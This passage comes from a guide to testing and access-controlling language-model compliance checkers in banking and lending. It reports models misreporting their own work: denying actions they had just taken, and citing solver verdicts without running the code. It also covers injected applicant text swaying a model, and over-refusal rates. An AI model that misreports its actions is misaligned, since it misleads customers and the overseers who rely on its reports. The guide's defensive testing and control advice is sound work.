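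A vendor's demonstration is likely to look more like Huyut's early pilot than the later test. In the pilot, every harness scored at least 97.3%. The manual had only 11 sections, and each customer sent a single message that stated how many days had passed. Huyut then lengthened the manual, combined requests, added a second message and had customers give calendar dates instead, and the averages fell to around 90%.

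Most of the remaining failures involved dates. Customers may withdraw from a consumer loan within 14 days, and the models handled these cases correctly only 67% to 71% of the time, whichever harness was used. The reviewer did not help here, probably because it miscounted in the same way. It helped with a 13-month limit on claims for unauthorised payments, raising correct handling from 68.8% to 87.5%. These were medium-sized models with their reasoning modes switched off, and stronger ones may well count the days correctly.

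### Testing what the system did

In 26% of the conversations with a violation, the model told the customer it had not taken an action that it had just taken. Typically it processed a late withdrawal and then, when the customer asked for an exception, replied that the deadline had passed and it could not process the request. Anyone who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal.

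The pattern was most common in the pipeline, at 41% of violations, partly because the model wrote its list of actions before the message. In several cases it corrected its date calculation halfway through the message, when the withdrawal was already on the list. The scripted follow-up may also have encouraged some of these denials, since it was worded as if the model had refused. Two language models identified the denials, and Huyut's blind coding of 100 conversations largely agreed with them. The exact share is uncertain, but a test clearly should score the action log and treat any message that contradicts it as a separate failure.

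A system can also reach the right result without following the required procedure. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in banking, insurance, healthcare and other regulated fields. The result was right in 69.3% of the 840 runs, but 80.1% of those successful runs broke a procedural requirement. For example, a US bank that wants written confirmation of an error reported by phone must tell the customer so and give the address to send it to. An agent can leave this out and still file the dispute correctly, and the filed dispute won't show the omission.

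The 80.1% depends heavily on another model's judgement. Code checked things like the order of steps, while a model judged the wording, and 329 of the 466 improper successes were classed as improper only because of the model's findings. An expert had reviewed 120 runs during development. The reported error rates imply that the judge passed ten runs that the expert had failed and failed four that the expert had passed, so it does not seem to have been too harsh. However, the team had used the same runs to refine the judge, so a buyer who uses a model as a judge should check it against experts on fresh cases.

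### What code should check and what a model should read

The 14-day limit does not need a language model at all once somebody has established the two dates. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, contrasts a rule that logs must be kept for 24 months, which a few lines of code can settle, with a rule that a disclosure must be adequate, which no code can. Many real rules contain both kinds of condition. If a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, someone has to judge whether a conflict is material, but software can compare the dates. The sensible unit to assign is therefore the single condition, and a reasonable division looks like this:

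| Condition | Who settles it | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Dates, amounts, counts and running totals | Code | Values just below, at and just above each limit |
| Order of steps, approvals and permissions | Code that reads the action log | Skipped, repeated and reversed steps |
| Facts buried in prose, such as the date a contract took effect | A model extracts the fact, and code applies the rule | The extracted fact, separately from the verdict |
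| Terms such as "adequate", "material" or "misleading" | A model or a person, with experts as the reference | Agreement with experts on real files |

Rhodes found that models do this sorting badly. Four models agreed almost perfectly on obvious examples but poorly on conditions taken from the EU's AI Act and US brokerage guidance, with kappas between 0.20 and 0.50. On the rules of a working credit agent, they erred in the same direction, classifying between 29% and 71% of the conditions that needed judgement as fit for code.

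One of those rules forbids the agent to set a field called "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. Looking up that field would only confirm the agent's own claim, because the agent fills it in. Only 24 of the agent's conditions needed judgement, the four models are no longer current, and another model supplied the reference labels for the regulatory text. Even so, it is safer for people to decide before launch which conditions code can check and which need judgement, and for code to rely on data that the agent cannot write.

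Having a model read the documents and code do the calculation can make a system much more accurate, as long as the model reads correctly. Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026), in *Time as Structure*, had a model extract dated events from British employment judgments and used code to compute the deadline for bringing a claim. On the cases that both methods answered, this combined method was right 90.2% of the time, against 61.2% when the same small model answered directly. But the combined method gave no answer in a third of the cases. If those count as errors, it was right on 60.4% of all cases, against 64.6% for direct answering.

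Most of the difficulty was in identifying the event that starts the time limit, such as the date of dismissal. An organisation that uses code for the arithmetic should therefore focus most of its testing on extraction. It should also let code produce the verdict, because GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the study, gave a verdict that contradicted its own working in two of seven responses, both times calling a late claim timely.

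When rules interact, a model can translate the law and the facts into formulas for a solver, a program that checks whether any set of values satisfies all of them. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (Hsia, Yu and Jiang, 2026) applied this method to 87 penalty cases from Taiwan's financial regulator. In one case, an insurer with too little capital had submitted an improvement plan but not carried it out, and the solver showed that the insurer could not avoid a penalty on these facts.

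The model's translation was correct at the first attempt in 75 of the 87 cases. The solver then scored 100% on finding lawful corrections, but the answer key also came from the solver, so that score does not show that the translations matched the law. The method also reworks any translation that fails to find a violation, which is possible only because every case was already known to be a violation. On a live file, a wrong translation would produce the same wrong verdict every time. *Know Your Limits* (2026) also records models reporting a solver's verdict without running the code, so the harness should run the solver and log the output.

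Rules written as code also need testing. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a model to turn written company policies into code that blocks forbidden actions by an agent. Automatic checks found structural defects in 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a retailer. One defective rule, based on the instruction "authenticate the user first", blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the tools that authenticate users, so the agent could not have served anyone.

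Other rules ran correctly as programs but misstated the policy. A telecom policy told staff to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the resulting rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue. Replaying old conversations exposed the mistake, because the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations that had gone well. After the rules were tested for what they must allow as well as what they must block, and then repaired, the share of the airline agent's consequential actions that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, and the retail agent's share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

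When a model must apply a complicated rule itself, testers should check its answers for correctness as well as consistency, because it can give the same wrong answer every time. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested rules with exceptions inside exceptions ("required unless B applies, unless C overrides B"). They work for Aethis, which sells a rule engine for such cases, and they chose cases that would expose models' difficulty with these rules. Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 right on one set of rules. The team ran each of the seven failures ten more times, and all 70 answers were wrong. A prompt designed to fix the problem cut wrongful rejections from seven to four but introduced 20 wrongful acceptances. Retesting only the seven failures would have shown the improvement but missed the new errors.

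Most of the failures disappeared within about a month, although the model's name had not changed. The next change might make the model worse, which is one reason to repeat tests after launch.

### How many clean cases are enough?

When a system handles every test case correctly, the number of cases determines how low an error rate the result supports. If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting n independent, randomly chosen cases all right is (1 − p)^n. With an error rate of 1% and 299 cases, this is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. A system that errs on 1% of cases or more would therefore get all 299 cases right less than one time in 20.

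The 95% upper bound U is the error rate at which a clean test has exactly a 5% chance:

(1 − U)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − U) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When U is small, ln(1 − U) is very close to −U, so:

U ≈ 3/n

Supporting a claim of "under 1%" takes about 300 clean cases, or 299 by the exact formula. Supporting "under 0.1%" takes about 2,995. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the same figure but warns that it is not a universal recommendation. Twenty clean cases support only "under 14%", though they might impress people in a demonstration.

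A test that allows no errors is hard on good systems. One with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass a 299-case test only 22% of the time. A larger test can allow a few errors and still support "under 1%":

| Errors allowed | Cases needed | Chance that a system with a 0.5% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% |

The team must choose a row before the test. If it starts with 299 cases, finds an error and then extends the test to 473, a bad system gets a second chance to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

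The calculation also assumes that the cases are a random sample of those the system will meet. If a vendor wrote the 300 files that a system passed, the result supports a claim only about the vendor's files. The cases must also be independent, and a large test can contain few independent cases. Zhyrko and colleagues made 427 test items by shifting the dates in seven court rulings. They treat the evidence as seven cases because a system that misreads one ruling will usually fail on all its variants. Passing all seven would support only the claim that the system's failure rate is under 35%.

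Reviewers must also be able to recognise errors. If they notice only 80% of them, 299 cases with no errors found support the claim that the error rate is under 1.25%, rather than under 1%. The test must use the version of the system that will go live, and cases that nobody used to improve it. A team that fixes its errors and reruns the same 299 files learns only that it has fixed the errors in those files. Using a fresh sample for each retest doesn't entirely solve this, because a system with a 1% error rate has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests.

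The number of files the bank must test depends on whether it measures errors as a share of all files or only of files in breach. If 2% of files are in breach, a checker that misses half of the breaches makes this mistake on only 1% of all files. A random sample of 299 files in which the checker makes no errors is consistent with it missing nearly half of the breaches. To support the claim that the checker misses under 1% of breaches, the bank needs 299 files that are in breach, and it would have to read about 15,000 random files to find them. Few organisations will do that, so most will have to accept a looser limit or collect known breaches from their records.

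### A test plan for a loan checker

Suppose a bank wants its credit officers to stop reading the rule checks that its loan checker marks "compliant". The main danger is then missed violations. The limits below are examples, and the bank would have to set its own based on what a bad loan costs.

1. **Set the limits.** Before any results exist, the head of credit risk signs two claims. The checker misses under 5% of the applications that contain a breach, and under 1% of all applications contain a breach that it marked "compliant". The bank also decides how many false alarms its officers can handle.

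2. **Divide the rules.** Two credit experts split each rule into conditions and assign them to code or to the model. Developers test the code on either side of every limit, including month ends and 29 February. They then replay last year's sound applications to find rules that would have blocked legitimate loans.

3. **Try to break the system on practice files.** Developers change a threshold in the policy and see whether the verdicts follow. They remove an annex, hide the decisive passage from retrieval, and add a persuasive letter from the applicant. They may use these files to improve the system, so the results do not count towards acceptance.

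4. **Freeze and repeat.** The bank fixes the model version, instructions, policy text, retrieval settings and tools. It runs 300 practice applications three times without changes, then once with each plausible alternative set-up. An expert reads every application whose verdict changes. If many of them are close to a limit, a condition that belongs in code has probably been left to the model.

5. **Test on known breaches.** The bank collects 93 unused applications with confirmed breaches and allows one miss, which is enough to support "under 5%". As many as possible should come from later audits, because a set made up only of breaches that officers noticed would leave out the hardest ones.

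6. **Test on ordinary applications.** The checker runs on 473 randomly chosen new applications while officers continue to decide every loan in the usual way. Two experts review each application against the whole policy without seeing the checker's verdicts, and a third settles their disagreements. The bank allows one application with a missed breach. It counts applications and not rule checks, since the dozens of checks on one file are not independent. The same sample gives the false-alarm rate. If this is around 5%, the formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) puts the margin of error at about two percentage points.

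7. **Compare the verdicts with the log.** For every application in steps 5 and 6, software confirms that the harness fetched the documents the checker cites, that the quoted passages exist, and that the recorded action matches the stated verdict. A mismatch counts as a failure even when the verdict is right.

8. **Act on the result.** If the checker meets both limits, officers can skip the checks it passes, apart from a continuing random sample. If it fails either one, they keep reading everything and use its verdicts as advice. The developers can then study the failures and try again, but the next acceptance test needs new applications.

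## Who may use the system, and what may it read and do?

A compliance checker can pass every test and still do harm if the wrong person changes its settings, or if it shows staff a file they have no right to see. Access controls are meant to prevent this. An organisation has to make four separate decisions: who may use or change the system, what the model may read for each user, what actions it may take, and what the people it judges may learn about it. Making one of these decisions does little to settle the others. For example, a bank may let only its own staff log in but still let the model open every client file for all of them.

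A bank that suspects a customer of laundering money sends the authorities a suspicious-activity report, and the customer must not learn that it exists. In the United States and the United Kingdom, telling the customer can be a crime. Suppose the bank runs two assistants built on language models, one that helps investigators review alerts and draft reports, and another that helps call-centre staff answer customers' questions. The bank has just filed a report about a customer when she rings to ask why her payment is on hold.

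### Using the system and changing it

Deciding who may use a system is easier than deciding what it may read and do. *Baseline Security Controls*, a checklist from the American research organisation RAND, tells organisations to let only authorised users reach a model's interface. Under role-based access control, which grants access by job, staff in the financial crime unit can open the investigators' assistant but call centre staff cannot. Each person should sign in under their own name, because a shared login makes it impossible to tell later who asked for what.

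Changes to the system need tighter control because a small edit can alter thousands of verdicts. As Yorke's referral rule showed, anyone who can edit the configuration or the threshold can also change how much work people check, perhaps without noticing. The same is true of anyone who can change the prompt, the policy text or the model version.

The usual safeguard is separation of duties, which means that no single person can make a sensitive change alone. For example, a manager with a backlog of money-laundering alerts can't clear it by quietly raising the alert threshold. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), written for organisations that buy AI services, recommends that different people request, approve and apply a new privilege. It also advises keeping the people who configure agents separate from those who oversee them. For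 the loan checker, a developer could propose a new prompt, the head of credit risk could approve it after seeing test results, and an operations team could install it. An auditor could read the record of these steps but not change anything.

Edits to the model's output deserve the same care. The Cloud Security Alliance wants a defined role for people who alter AI-generated output, a second person to authorise the change, and a third to review it. In the bank, an investigator who changes a draft's conclusion from "report" to "close" should not also sign the closure.

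One person should be able to switch the system off at once without the normal approvals, but restarting it should require them. Stopping the checker for an afternoon usually costs less than letting it approve bad loans for that time. Approving a model version also means little if the supplier can change the model without changing its name, as seems to have happened in the Aethis tests, so the bank should use a fixed, dated version where the supplier offers one.

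### What the model may read for each user

Programs usually sign in to a document store with a service account, which belongs to the software rather than to a person. If the call-centre assistant's service account can open every record, the model can receive documents that its user cannot open. When the worker asks why the payment is on hold, the search returns the most relevant passage, which is an investigator's note about the report. The model summarises the note, and the worker reads the summary to the customer. No one has to break into the system for this to happen. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program with broad authority uses it on behalf of someone who lacks it.

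*Permit* (2026), a paper on controlling what models generate, mentions two common remedies in systems with retrieval: filtering the documents and redacting sensitive fields from the finished answer.

It is safest to filter documents before the search. Software compares the user's permissions with each document's label and searches only the documents the user may open. The model never receives the restricted documents, so it cannot repeat them, however the user words the question. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, distinguishes such fixed permission checks from filters that learn to recognise restricted content. Unlike a fixed check, which gives the same result every time, a learned filter has an error rate. In *ARBITER* (2025), a filter built on a language model enforced access rules with 85% accuracy on synthetic data, which would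 be far too low for suspicious-activity reports.

A fixed check depends on correct labels, so if an investigator pastes a sentence about the report into the customer's general notes, the filter will let it through. A summary, a saved conversation or a search index can also hold the secret after someone has locked the original. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes designs that check permissions a second time, just before the retrieved text enters the model. This helps when someone has lost access since the index was last updated.

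Redacting the model's answer afterwards works for secrets that consist of a particular string, such as an account number. It works poorly for a suspicious-activity report, because the report's very existence is secret and a blacked-out line shows that something is there. The model might also hint at the report by writing that it "cannot discuss an ongoing review" or by advising the worker not to promise a release date. A redaction program looking for the words "suspicious-activity report" would miss both. The bank can use redaction as a second layer but should not rely on it.

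A worker who sees "Access denied" or "one hidden result" learns that a restricted report exists, even if the filter hides its contents. The assistant should behave exactly as it would if there were no report. The bank also needs a neutral sentence to explain delayed payments, and it must use the same sentence for ordinary delays, or staff will soon learn what it means.

Filtering by user doesn't solve every case, since some users are allowed to see the secret. An investigator may read the report and then ask the assistant to draft a letter to the customer. *Protection Is Not One Event* points out that an organisation can block all unauthorised retrieval and still not know what happens when the user is authorised. The permission has to depend on both who asked for the output and who will receive it. The simplest design is to draft customer letters in a fresh session that can read only records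 the customer may know about.

Some systems also ask users why they want the data. *Data Product MCP* (Tonnarelli, Scaramuzza and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that lets staff query company databases in ordinary language. A user requests access to a dataset and declares a purpose, and the dataset's owner can review requests or allow some automatically. Before each query runs, software confirms that the user has active access, and then a language model compares the query with the data's terms of use. Checking queries before they run is sensible because a refused query returns no data to redact. However, users can easily invent a purpose. The 16 data-governance experts who assessed the system liked the idea, but they saw only a demonstration, which does not show how often the check blocks a forbidden query.

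### What the model may do

Permission to read data does not by itself give an AI system permission to act on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides a system's authority into rights to access data, make inferences, use tools and act. According to the paper, traditional access control covers only access to data, and the other rights need control at the moment of action. Inference is easy to overlook. For example, the call-centre assistant might never see the report but still tell the worker that a long hold after several foreign transfers "usually means a money-laundering report". The bank therefore has to restrict both what the assistant reads and what it says about the causes of a hold.

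**Least privilege for tools.** An agent should have only the tools its task requires. The investigators' assistant needs to read alerts, look up transactions and save a draft, but not to email customers, close accounts or file the report. Leaving out the email tool is much safer than including it and telling the model not to use it. Each tool should also be narrow. A tool that fetches the transactions for one open case is better than one that runs any query on the database.

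Each agent also needs its own identity. RAND and the Cloud Security Alliance both recommend this, and RAND specifically recommends a unique access token for each application. If four agents share an account, the bank can't tell which one opened a file or withdraw one agent's access without stopping the other three. When an agent works for a person, the harness should pass both identities to the tool, and the tool should allow only actions that both the agent and the person are allowed to take.

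Those permissions should expire. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends granting privileged access for a limited time and leaving no standing access afterward. For example, an agent could receive a credential that works only for one case and expires after fifteen minutes. The credential would be useless to someone who stole it the next day, and a malfunctioning agent couldn't use it to open other customers' files.

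**Approval before irreversible steps.** A named officer should approve the exact text or action before the agent sends a letter, files a report or closes an account, because the bank cannot easily undo these steps. Software should tie the approval to that version, so that any later edit by the agent cancels it. Steps that the bank can easily undo, such as saving a draft, can go ahead without approval, because officers who have to approve everything will probably stop reading what they approve.

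Ordinary code outside the model should enforce all of these limits, and every tool call should have to pass through that code. A model may still try to email a customer even if its prompt forbids it, but a mail server that rejects the agent's credential will block the email.

This matters more because text that outsiders submit can sway a model. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* explains that checking the user's identity doesn't prevent this, because the text may arrive in a document that anyone is allowed to read. Designers should assume that the model will sometimes err in an applicant's favour, and limit the consequences. One way is to have a model without any tools read the submitted documents and pass on only fixed fields, such as a date or an amount, which code checks for type and range. Another component, which never sees the original text, then takes the next step. A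 bank can also list everything an agent could do with its current permissions if its judgement were completely wrong. For the investigators' assistant, the list should be short: saving a bad draft, or leaving out something the investigator needed to see.

### Five controls from an identity-checking system

Few organisations have described how such limits worked in a regulated business. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that check applicants' identities for a US consumer credit product. The agents at first used service accounts with far more access than any task needed. Access reviews flagged these permissions because no job role justified them. No agent had misused a tool, but the institution could not show, as it was required to, that its agents were unable to act beyond their task.

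Guda and colleagues derive five controls that should apply while the system is running. The table lists each one next to the closest recommendation in the other two documents.

| Control | What it requires | Nearest item in RAND's controls for systems in use | Nearest item in the Cloud Security Alliance's identity controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case number on every step | Every tool call, policy lookup, model call and decision carries the same case number | Regular audits of interactions with the model | Unique agent identities, and access logs that give a purpose |
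| Least-privilege tools | An agent can use only the tools allowed for its role and workflow | Unique tokens and minimum privileges | Limits on each agent's tools, and time-limited privileges |
| Current policy | The system uses only a policy version that is approved and in force | None | None |
| Redaction before the model | The model receives selected fields without personal details, and never the raw document | Filters for sensitive inputs | Access by need to know |
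| Traceable decision | The case number alone leads to the tools, policy, redactions and factors behind the decision | None | Access logs, but no record for each decision |

A gate in front of the tools enforces most of this. When an agent requests a tool, software attaches the case number and checks that the agent's role permits the call. It then checks that the data may cross the boundary of the institution's own systems and that the policy behind the request is current. Only then does it log the request and run the tool. A failed check stops the call and sends the case to a person. At the end, software gathers every logged event for the case and looks for gaps. If anything is missing, the system issues no decision and a person takes over. (What the log should contain is a question for human review.)

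Unlike the redaction of answers, this redaction happens before the model receives any data. Software extracts the few fields that the check needs, replaces personal details with codes, and keeps the key to those codes inside the institution. This hides customers' identities from an outside model supplier and limits how much submitted text can influence the model, although an extracted field can still contain a misleading value. However, the agents could not handle cases that depended on information outside the chosen fields, so those cases went to reviewers.

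The other two documents have a wider scope. RAND's list covers encryption, firewalls and the monitoring of misuse, and is short enough for a small organisation to work through. The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix is much longer and includes measures that the five controls leave out, such as separation of duties, access reviews at least once a year, and approval by several people for high-risk actions. The five controls, in turn, link each action to a particular case and policy version, which compliance decisions need and general security checklists tend to omit. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, plans its own series of security controls for AI agents but does not expect to finish it until 2027.

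None of these lists comes with a measurement of how much harm it prevents. Guda and colleagues report that about four in five cases finished on the same day, compared with a median of two to three days under the old process of rules and manual review. The remaining fifth went to reviewers and took up to a week. These figures measure speed, and most of the improvement presumably comes from automation rather than from the controls. The operational and audit records are confidential, and the team's published code runs on synthetic data.

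The best evidence is for attaching the case number to every tool call. The original system had logs, but nobody could reliably connect a tool call to the applicant it concerned. Once every call carried the case number, internal auditors could rebuild the whole chain for any case. This is a before-and-after comparison at one institution, reported by people who built the system, but the mechanism is simple enough to be convincing. An organisation that is still building its tools should include the case number from the start, because adding it later meant the team had to alter and retest every existing tool.

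The paper also proves that the final check passes a case exactly when all five controls held. The proof is less impressive than it sounds, since the final check mostly tests the conditions that define the controls. It also depends on five assumptions:

- No tool call or model call bypasses the gate.
- The log records every field that the checks need.
- The permission lists, policy labels and redaction software are correct.
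- The redaction software itself runs inside the permitted region.
- Nobody can alter or delete log entries.

Guda and colleagues say the main way the guarantee can fail in practice is for something to bypass the gate. One forgotten script with its own password is enough to do this. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the decision was right, so a wrongful refusal would pass if its paperwork was in order.

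Another gap is that the final check runs after the agents have used their tools, so it can hold back a decision but can't take back a letter that a tool has already sent. The gate checks permissions and policy before each tool call but doesn't ask a person for approval. A bank that copied this design would have to add human approval for irreversible steps.

The five controls also don't cap how often an agent uses a permitted tool. If a credit bureau accepts 1,000 requests an hour and each case needs two, the system can handle at most 500 cases an hour, and an agent stuck in a loop could use up the allowance by itself. Limiting the number of calls requires a separate cap. Guda and colleagues credit least privilege with limiting this demand, but a list of permitted tools restricts only which tools an agent can call.

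The most instructive failure involved the current-policy control. The compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but a person still had to sign off on the new policy text before the agents could use it. In the meantime the agents kept applying the old version, and internal audit discovered the problem. The control as first written would not have caught this, because the old version was still the latest approved one. Guda and colleagues propose sending affected cases to a person whenever a newer version is waiting for approval. Their account is inconsistent about whether the sign-off step caused the delay or was added after the failure as a remedy. Either way, separation of duties takes time, and a system needs a rule for cases that arrive while a new policy awaits approval.

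Access controls can also shut out people who are entitled to use a system. About one in nine applicants had only one working contact channel, usually because they had lost access to an old email address. The product required two for its login check, so these applicants could not use the automated process. The institution considered a separate route for them but decided it would cost too much.

### What the people it judges may see

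People and companies facing a compliance decision have good reasons to want to see how the system works. They need to know the rules in order to follow them, and they need the reasons for a decision in order to contest it. Outsiders may also notice errors that the organisation has missed.

A Dutch court considered these interests in a case about SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), which the government used to detect benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. The legislation allowed SyRI to link 17 broad categories of personal data from public bodies. Its risk model gave points for each indicator and flagged cases for investigation if they scored above a cut-off. The government kept the indicators secret, arguing that citizens could otherwise adjust their behaviour. The Hague District Court (2020) ruled in February that the SyRI legislation breached the right to private life in Article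 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

Secrecy was central to the ruling. The state described SyRI as a simple decision tree, but the court could not verify this because the state had not disclosed the model. Citizens could hardly defend themselves against a risk report, and the law did not require anyone to tell them that one existed. No one could check whether the model discriminated, which was a serious concern because the government had used it only in so-called problem districts. Officials checked for false positives by hand, but the court found this insufficient because their method for making the final selection was also secret.

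The Hague District Court's ruling, which people often cite in support of transparency, does not require full publication. The court refused to order the state to give the claimants the model. It accepted that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to intrude on private life, and it did not consider risk profiles unlawful in themselves. It objected to secrecy without "further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight", to the amount of data involved, and to the lack of an independent review beforehand. A secret model that an independent body could inspect might therefore have fared better, though the court did not decide that.

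### When people tailor what they submit

The government's worry about changed behaviour was reasonable. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, provide the basic model for studying it. A judge publishes a rule f that gives each application +1 for acceptance or −1 for rejection. An applicant with true features x can submit altered features y, at a cost c(x, y), and chooses the y that maximises:

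f(y) − c(x, y)

A rejected applicant would gain 2 by being accepted, so they will alter the application if the burden of making it acceptable is less than 2. The judge wants verdicts that match the true features, and can plan for these alterations when setting the rule.

Suppose a lender wants to accept applicants whose true score is above 60. Acceptance is worth £2,000 to each applicant. Most can raise their apparent score for £200 a point, so they gain if they need fewer than ten extra points. Those without an adviser pay £400 a point, so they gain only if they need fewer than five. The table shows how high an applicant's true score must be for acceptance to be worth the cost of raising the apparent score.

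| Published pass mark | Applicants who pay £200 a point | Applicants who pay £400 a point |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Above 50 | Above 55 |
| 65 | Above 55 | Above 60 |
| 70 | Above 60 | Above 65 |

If everyone paid £200, a pass mark of 70 would separate qualified from unqualified applicants perfectly. But an honest applicant with a true score of 62 would have to spend £1,600 to look like a 70. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls the average cost to qualified people the "social burden" of a rule. With both groups present, no single pass mark is right for everyone, because 70 turns away qualified people who can't afford the adviser and 65 lets in unqualified people who can. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) analyses this kind of inequality and compares it to unequal access to test preparation.

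Keeping the pass mark secret can increase a lender's errors. If the lender sets it at 70 because it expects exaggeration, and applicants believe it is 60, an honest applicant with 62 changes nothing and gets refused. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the decision-maker's error rate under a hidden rule minus its error rate under a published one, and gives conditions under which publishing the rule reduces errors. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) finds that secrecy can also increase errors when the decision-maker keeps updating the rule and applicants respond to an average of past versions.

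Secrecy sometimes helps. In the example, a hidden pass mark of 60 would work perfectly if nobody knew enough to exaggerate. Hardt and colleagues accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary, but they don't consider it a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions. A consultancy that has handled 200 applications will have a better idea of what passes than a family business applying for the first time. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes earlier work in which unequal access to past decisions produced unfair results.

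The basic model ignores the possibility that a changed submission reflects a real improvement, which matters for compliance. A company that learns it needs a risk analysis may carry one out, as the regulator wants, or it may have a language model write something that merely looks like one. Openness is therefore safest for requirements that are about as hard to fake as to meet. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spammer who could avoid detection by removing a malicious link, but then the message would no longer serve its purpose. A statement that comes directly from an applicant's bank is similarly hard to fake, while a persuasive paragraph takes almost no effort to produce. In the *ReguSim* tests, Claude Fable accepted more bad orders when it also read the trader's justification. It would be better to fix this weakness than to publish it, because publishing it would mostly help people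 trying to get bad submissions approved.

Disclosure can also be partial. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), applicants learn only that the true rule belongs to a certain set. The smaller the set, the more they know, and a set containing one rule amounts to full disclosure. Applicants can narrow the set by watching decisions, so an organisation shouldn't expect its hidden indicators to stay hidden for years.

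For most compliance checkers, this supports publishing the requirements, the kinds of evidence that satisfy them, the fact that a model is used, and its measured error rates. Each applicant should also receive the facts and main reasons behind their own result. The exact prompt, the fraud indicators and the selection of cases for spot checks can stay confidential, as long as an independent reviewer can see and test them. The *SyRI* judgment makes it hard for a public body to omit this independent review.

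Letting applicants query the model that judges their files is riskier than describing the model to them. Suppose a file that should fail has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, because results vary between runs and with small changes in wording. If the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A company seeking approval for its own AI system could rewrite the technical documentation until the regulator's model accepted it, without changing the system. An organisation can still offer a tool that tells applicants whether a document is missing or out of date, which helps honest applicants a great deal. It should not let applicants query the model that makes the final judgement, or should at least limit the number of attempts and keep every draft.

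The customer whose payment is on hold can have very little of this. The bank can publish that it monitors transactions and that it may ask where money came from, but it can't confirm or deny that it has reported her, and she must not be able to test transactions on the monitoring model. Since she can't contest a report she doesn't know about, someone else has to check for her, such as an auditor with clearance who reads a sample of reports and the alerts that led to them.

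The bank should also keep the report away from its loan checker. Guda and colleagues explain that US law requires a lender that refuses credit to give reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered. If the report had influenced the refusal, a letter that gave the reasons accurately could reveal the report.

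## Can a language model enforce access rules itself?

A language model can follow access rules most of the time, but not reliably enough to be the only barrier between a user and restricted data. In tests, models given a user's role and permissions still disclose some data the user is not allowed to see, and they refuse some requests they should answer. Ordinary code should therefore enforce any permission that an organisation can write as a list of files, columns or tools. The model can help with permissions that depend on the meaning of text, which code handles badly.

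Organisations would like the model to enforce more of the access rules itself, partly because of cost. A bank would rather run one assistant for everyone than maintain a separate model or document index for each job role. Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar write in *ACCESS DENIED INC* that simple filtering by clearance level can also cause performance and privacy problems. Some permissions apply to facts rather than files. A call-centre worker may be allowed to know that a payment is on hold but not that the bank has reported the customer. One paragraph may contain both facts, so filtering out the whole document would hide the hold as well.

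The model should answer when the user's role permits it and refuse otherwise, which researchers call role-conditioned refusal. The model can fail by disclosing information the role bars or by refusing requests the role allows (over-refusal). Tests have to count both errors, because a model that refuses every request would make no disclosure errors.

### Stating the rules in the prompt

The simplest approach is to put the user's role and permissions in the prompt. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei and Yang, 2026) tests this on databases. Given a user's question in ordinary language, the model must either write a database query that answers it or refuse. The test has 21,502 cases, built from three existing collections by pairing questions about 53 databases with invented job roles. Each cell of the table gives the violation rate, then the over-refusal rate, both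 as shares of all requests.

| Model | Spider (easiest) | BIRD | LiveSQLBench (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% / 2.0% | 10.5% / 0.7% | 17.8% / 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% / 3.0% | 7.7% / 1.8% | 13.3% / 8.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 2.1% / 2.4% | 8.8% / 1.4% | 26.8% / 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% / 2.1% | 21.2% / 0.9% | 35.3% / 3.8% |

The over-refusal rates look small partly because the roles allow few of the harder requests. Models should have answered only about 24% of the LiveSQLBench cases, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's 8.6% over-refusal rate means it refused roughly a third of those. These models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

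Leaving the barred columns out of the database description given to the model raised GPT-5 mini's violation rate on BIRD from 12.7% to 26.8%. The model could no longer see which data it lacked, so it often answered from other columns when it should have refused. About two-thirds of these violations used only permitted columns, so they disclosed no barred data but answered a different question from the one the user asked. In the remaining third, the model correctly guessed the names of columns it had not been shown, and a database with its own permissions would have rejected those queries.

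### Adding a separate check

Another approach uses two models. One writes the query without considering permissions, and the other checks it against the policy before it runs. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with a single prompt on about 55,000 questions from Spider and BIRD. Each database had four roles, with access ranging from the whole database to a few harmless tables. The table gives each system's F1 score for identifying the requests it should refuse.

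| Model | Spider, one prompt | Spider, separate check | BIRD, one prompt | BIRD, separate check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
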